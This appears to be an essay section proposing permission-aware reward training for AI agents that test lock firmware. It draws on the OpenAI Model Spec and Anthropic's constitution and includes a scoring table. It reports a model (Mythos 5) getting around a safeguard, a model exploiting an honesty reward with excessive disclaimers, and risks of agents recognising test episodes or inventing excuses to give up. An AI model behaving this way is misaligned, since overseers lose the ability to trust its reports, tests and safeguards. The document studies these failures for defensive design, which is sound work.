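OpenAI's equivalent of the constitution is its Model Spec. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation ("An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI"). Instructions are usually the clearest signal of that intent, and the model needs judgment in situations they don't cover.

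The September 2025 edition has more specific advice on side effects. A model should keep them small and reversible, for example by copying a file before editing it. If it is unsure about an action such as deleting files, it should check with the user, and it should sometimes pause until it has explicit approval.

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should look for ways to keep working while it waits for an answer, but take special care before a destructive act, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. It should also be slow to conclude that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard doesn't apply, and should report that it can't do a task rather than get around a safeguard. Mythos 5 did almost exactly what this passage warns against, so a good written rule doesn't ensure a model follows it.

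Both documents rely on judgment rather than a fixed list of forbidden acts. This suits office work, but a model needs to know a good deal about hardware to recognize that writing to a fuse is permanent, more like deleting a file than editing one.

OpenAI puts some of the detail about when a model should get approval in a separate confirmation policy. Developers can adjust the policy, and OpenAI has trained models to follow it since GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports that in the workplace tests, providing the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. A lock company could use such a policy to require approval for every bootloader change without waiting for a new model.

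### A proposal for devices

None of this published training covers permission to test hardware. The following proposal combines these methods for that purpose, and nobody appears to have tried it.

The agent would train on pairs of episodes that differ only in permission. In both, a user asks it to copy a lock's firmware and then install a new version. In one episode, the scope allows both acts for that lock's serial number, and in the other it allows only the copy. The agent earns a point in the permitted episode if it finishes both steps. In the forbidden one, it earns a point if it makes the copy, leaves the firmware unchanged and reports that it skipped the installation. It loses three points for a forbidden installation and 0.2 points for asking a question that the scope already answers.

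| The agent's habit | Permitted episode | Forbidden episode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs every time | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks every time and follows the answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Checks the scope and follows it | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent can't get the best score by refusing everything, because both episodes contain permitted work. The scoring also determines when asking is worthwhile. An agent that never asks, and judges permission correctly in a share *a* of episodes, averages (5*a* − 3) ÷ 2. This exceeds 0.8 only if *a* is above 92%, so a less reliable agent does better by asking. For a permanent write, the developer could raise the penalty to ten points, and the agent would then need to be right about 97% of the time to score higher without asking.

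Other pairs could change the date, the serial number or whether a saved copy exists. In some pairs, an alarming act should be permitted, such as an approved fuse write on sample A, and a harmless-looking one forbidden, such as a request for the office-door lock's serial number. Otherwise the agent could learn to judge acts by how dangerous they look.

OpenAI's simulated user could also be adapted to bench testing. Partway through an episode, a simulated colleague could move the cable to another lock or add an access code. If the colleague moved the cable, the agent would earn its reward only if it noticed the new serial number before writing to the lock. If the colleague added a code, the agent would have to keep that code when it restored the lock's memory.

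The training should also include reasons. Following Kutasov and colleagues, a developer could write conversations in which a human tester asks for advice, such as whether to try opening the office door with a key found in another lock. The answer would explain why the tester shouldn't, including who could be harmed.

Most training episodes would have to run on emulators, because the agent would ruin many real locks. The same scope should apply whether or not the agent believes the lock is real, so it gains nothing by deciding it is in a simulation.

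### What the agent might learn instead

The agent may learn to recognize the training episodes. Pairs make this harder because the two versions differ only in the permission, but the agent could still learn to check a scope only when it appears in a familiar form. The developer should therefore reserve some kinds of device, obstacle and permission for testing. Otherwise, training on test-like cases could raise the score while hiding the remaining problem, the danger Kutasov and colleagues describe.

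An agent rewarded for accepting failure may also give up too easily. Among the training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning, nearly a fifth involved a made-up excuse to give up, and this reward could encourage more of them. Each impossible task should therefore be paired with a solvable version in which the same excuse earns no reward. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 is a reason to measure laziness directly before attributing it to the new tasks.

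Constant questions are a more difficult problem. People stop reading requests that come too often, but a penalty for asking can discourage the one question that would save a device. The proposed penalty applies only when the scope already contains the answer. An agent that doesn't know what an area of memory does should be able to ask without penalty.

Finally, the agent may learn to write whatever reports the grader scores highly. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, partly because the model was exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. An agent rewarded for reporting a blocked step could hide the important line among a dozen trivial warnings. The grader should check the report against the recorded traffic and the lock's memory, and give no credit for warnings about limits the agent never encountered.
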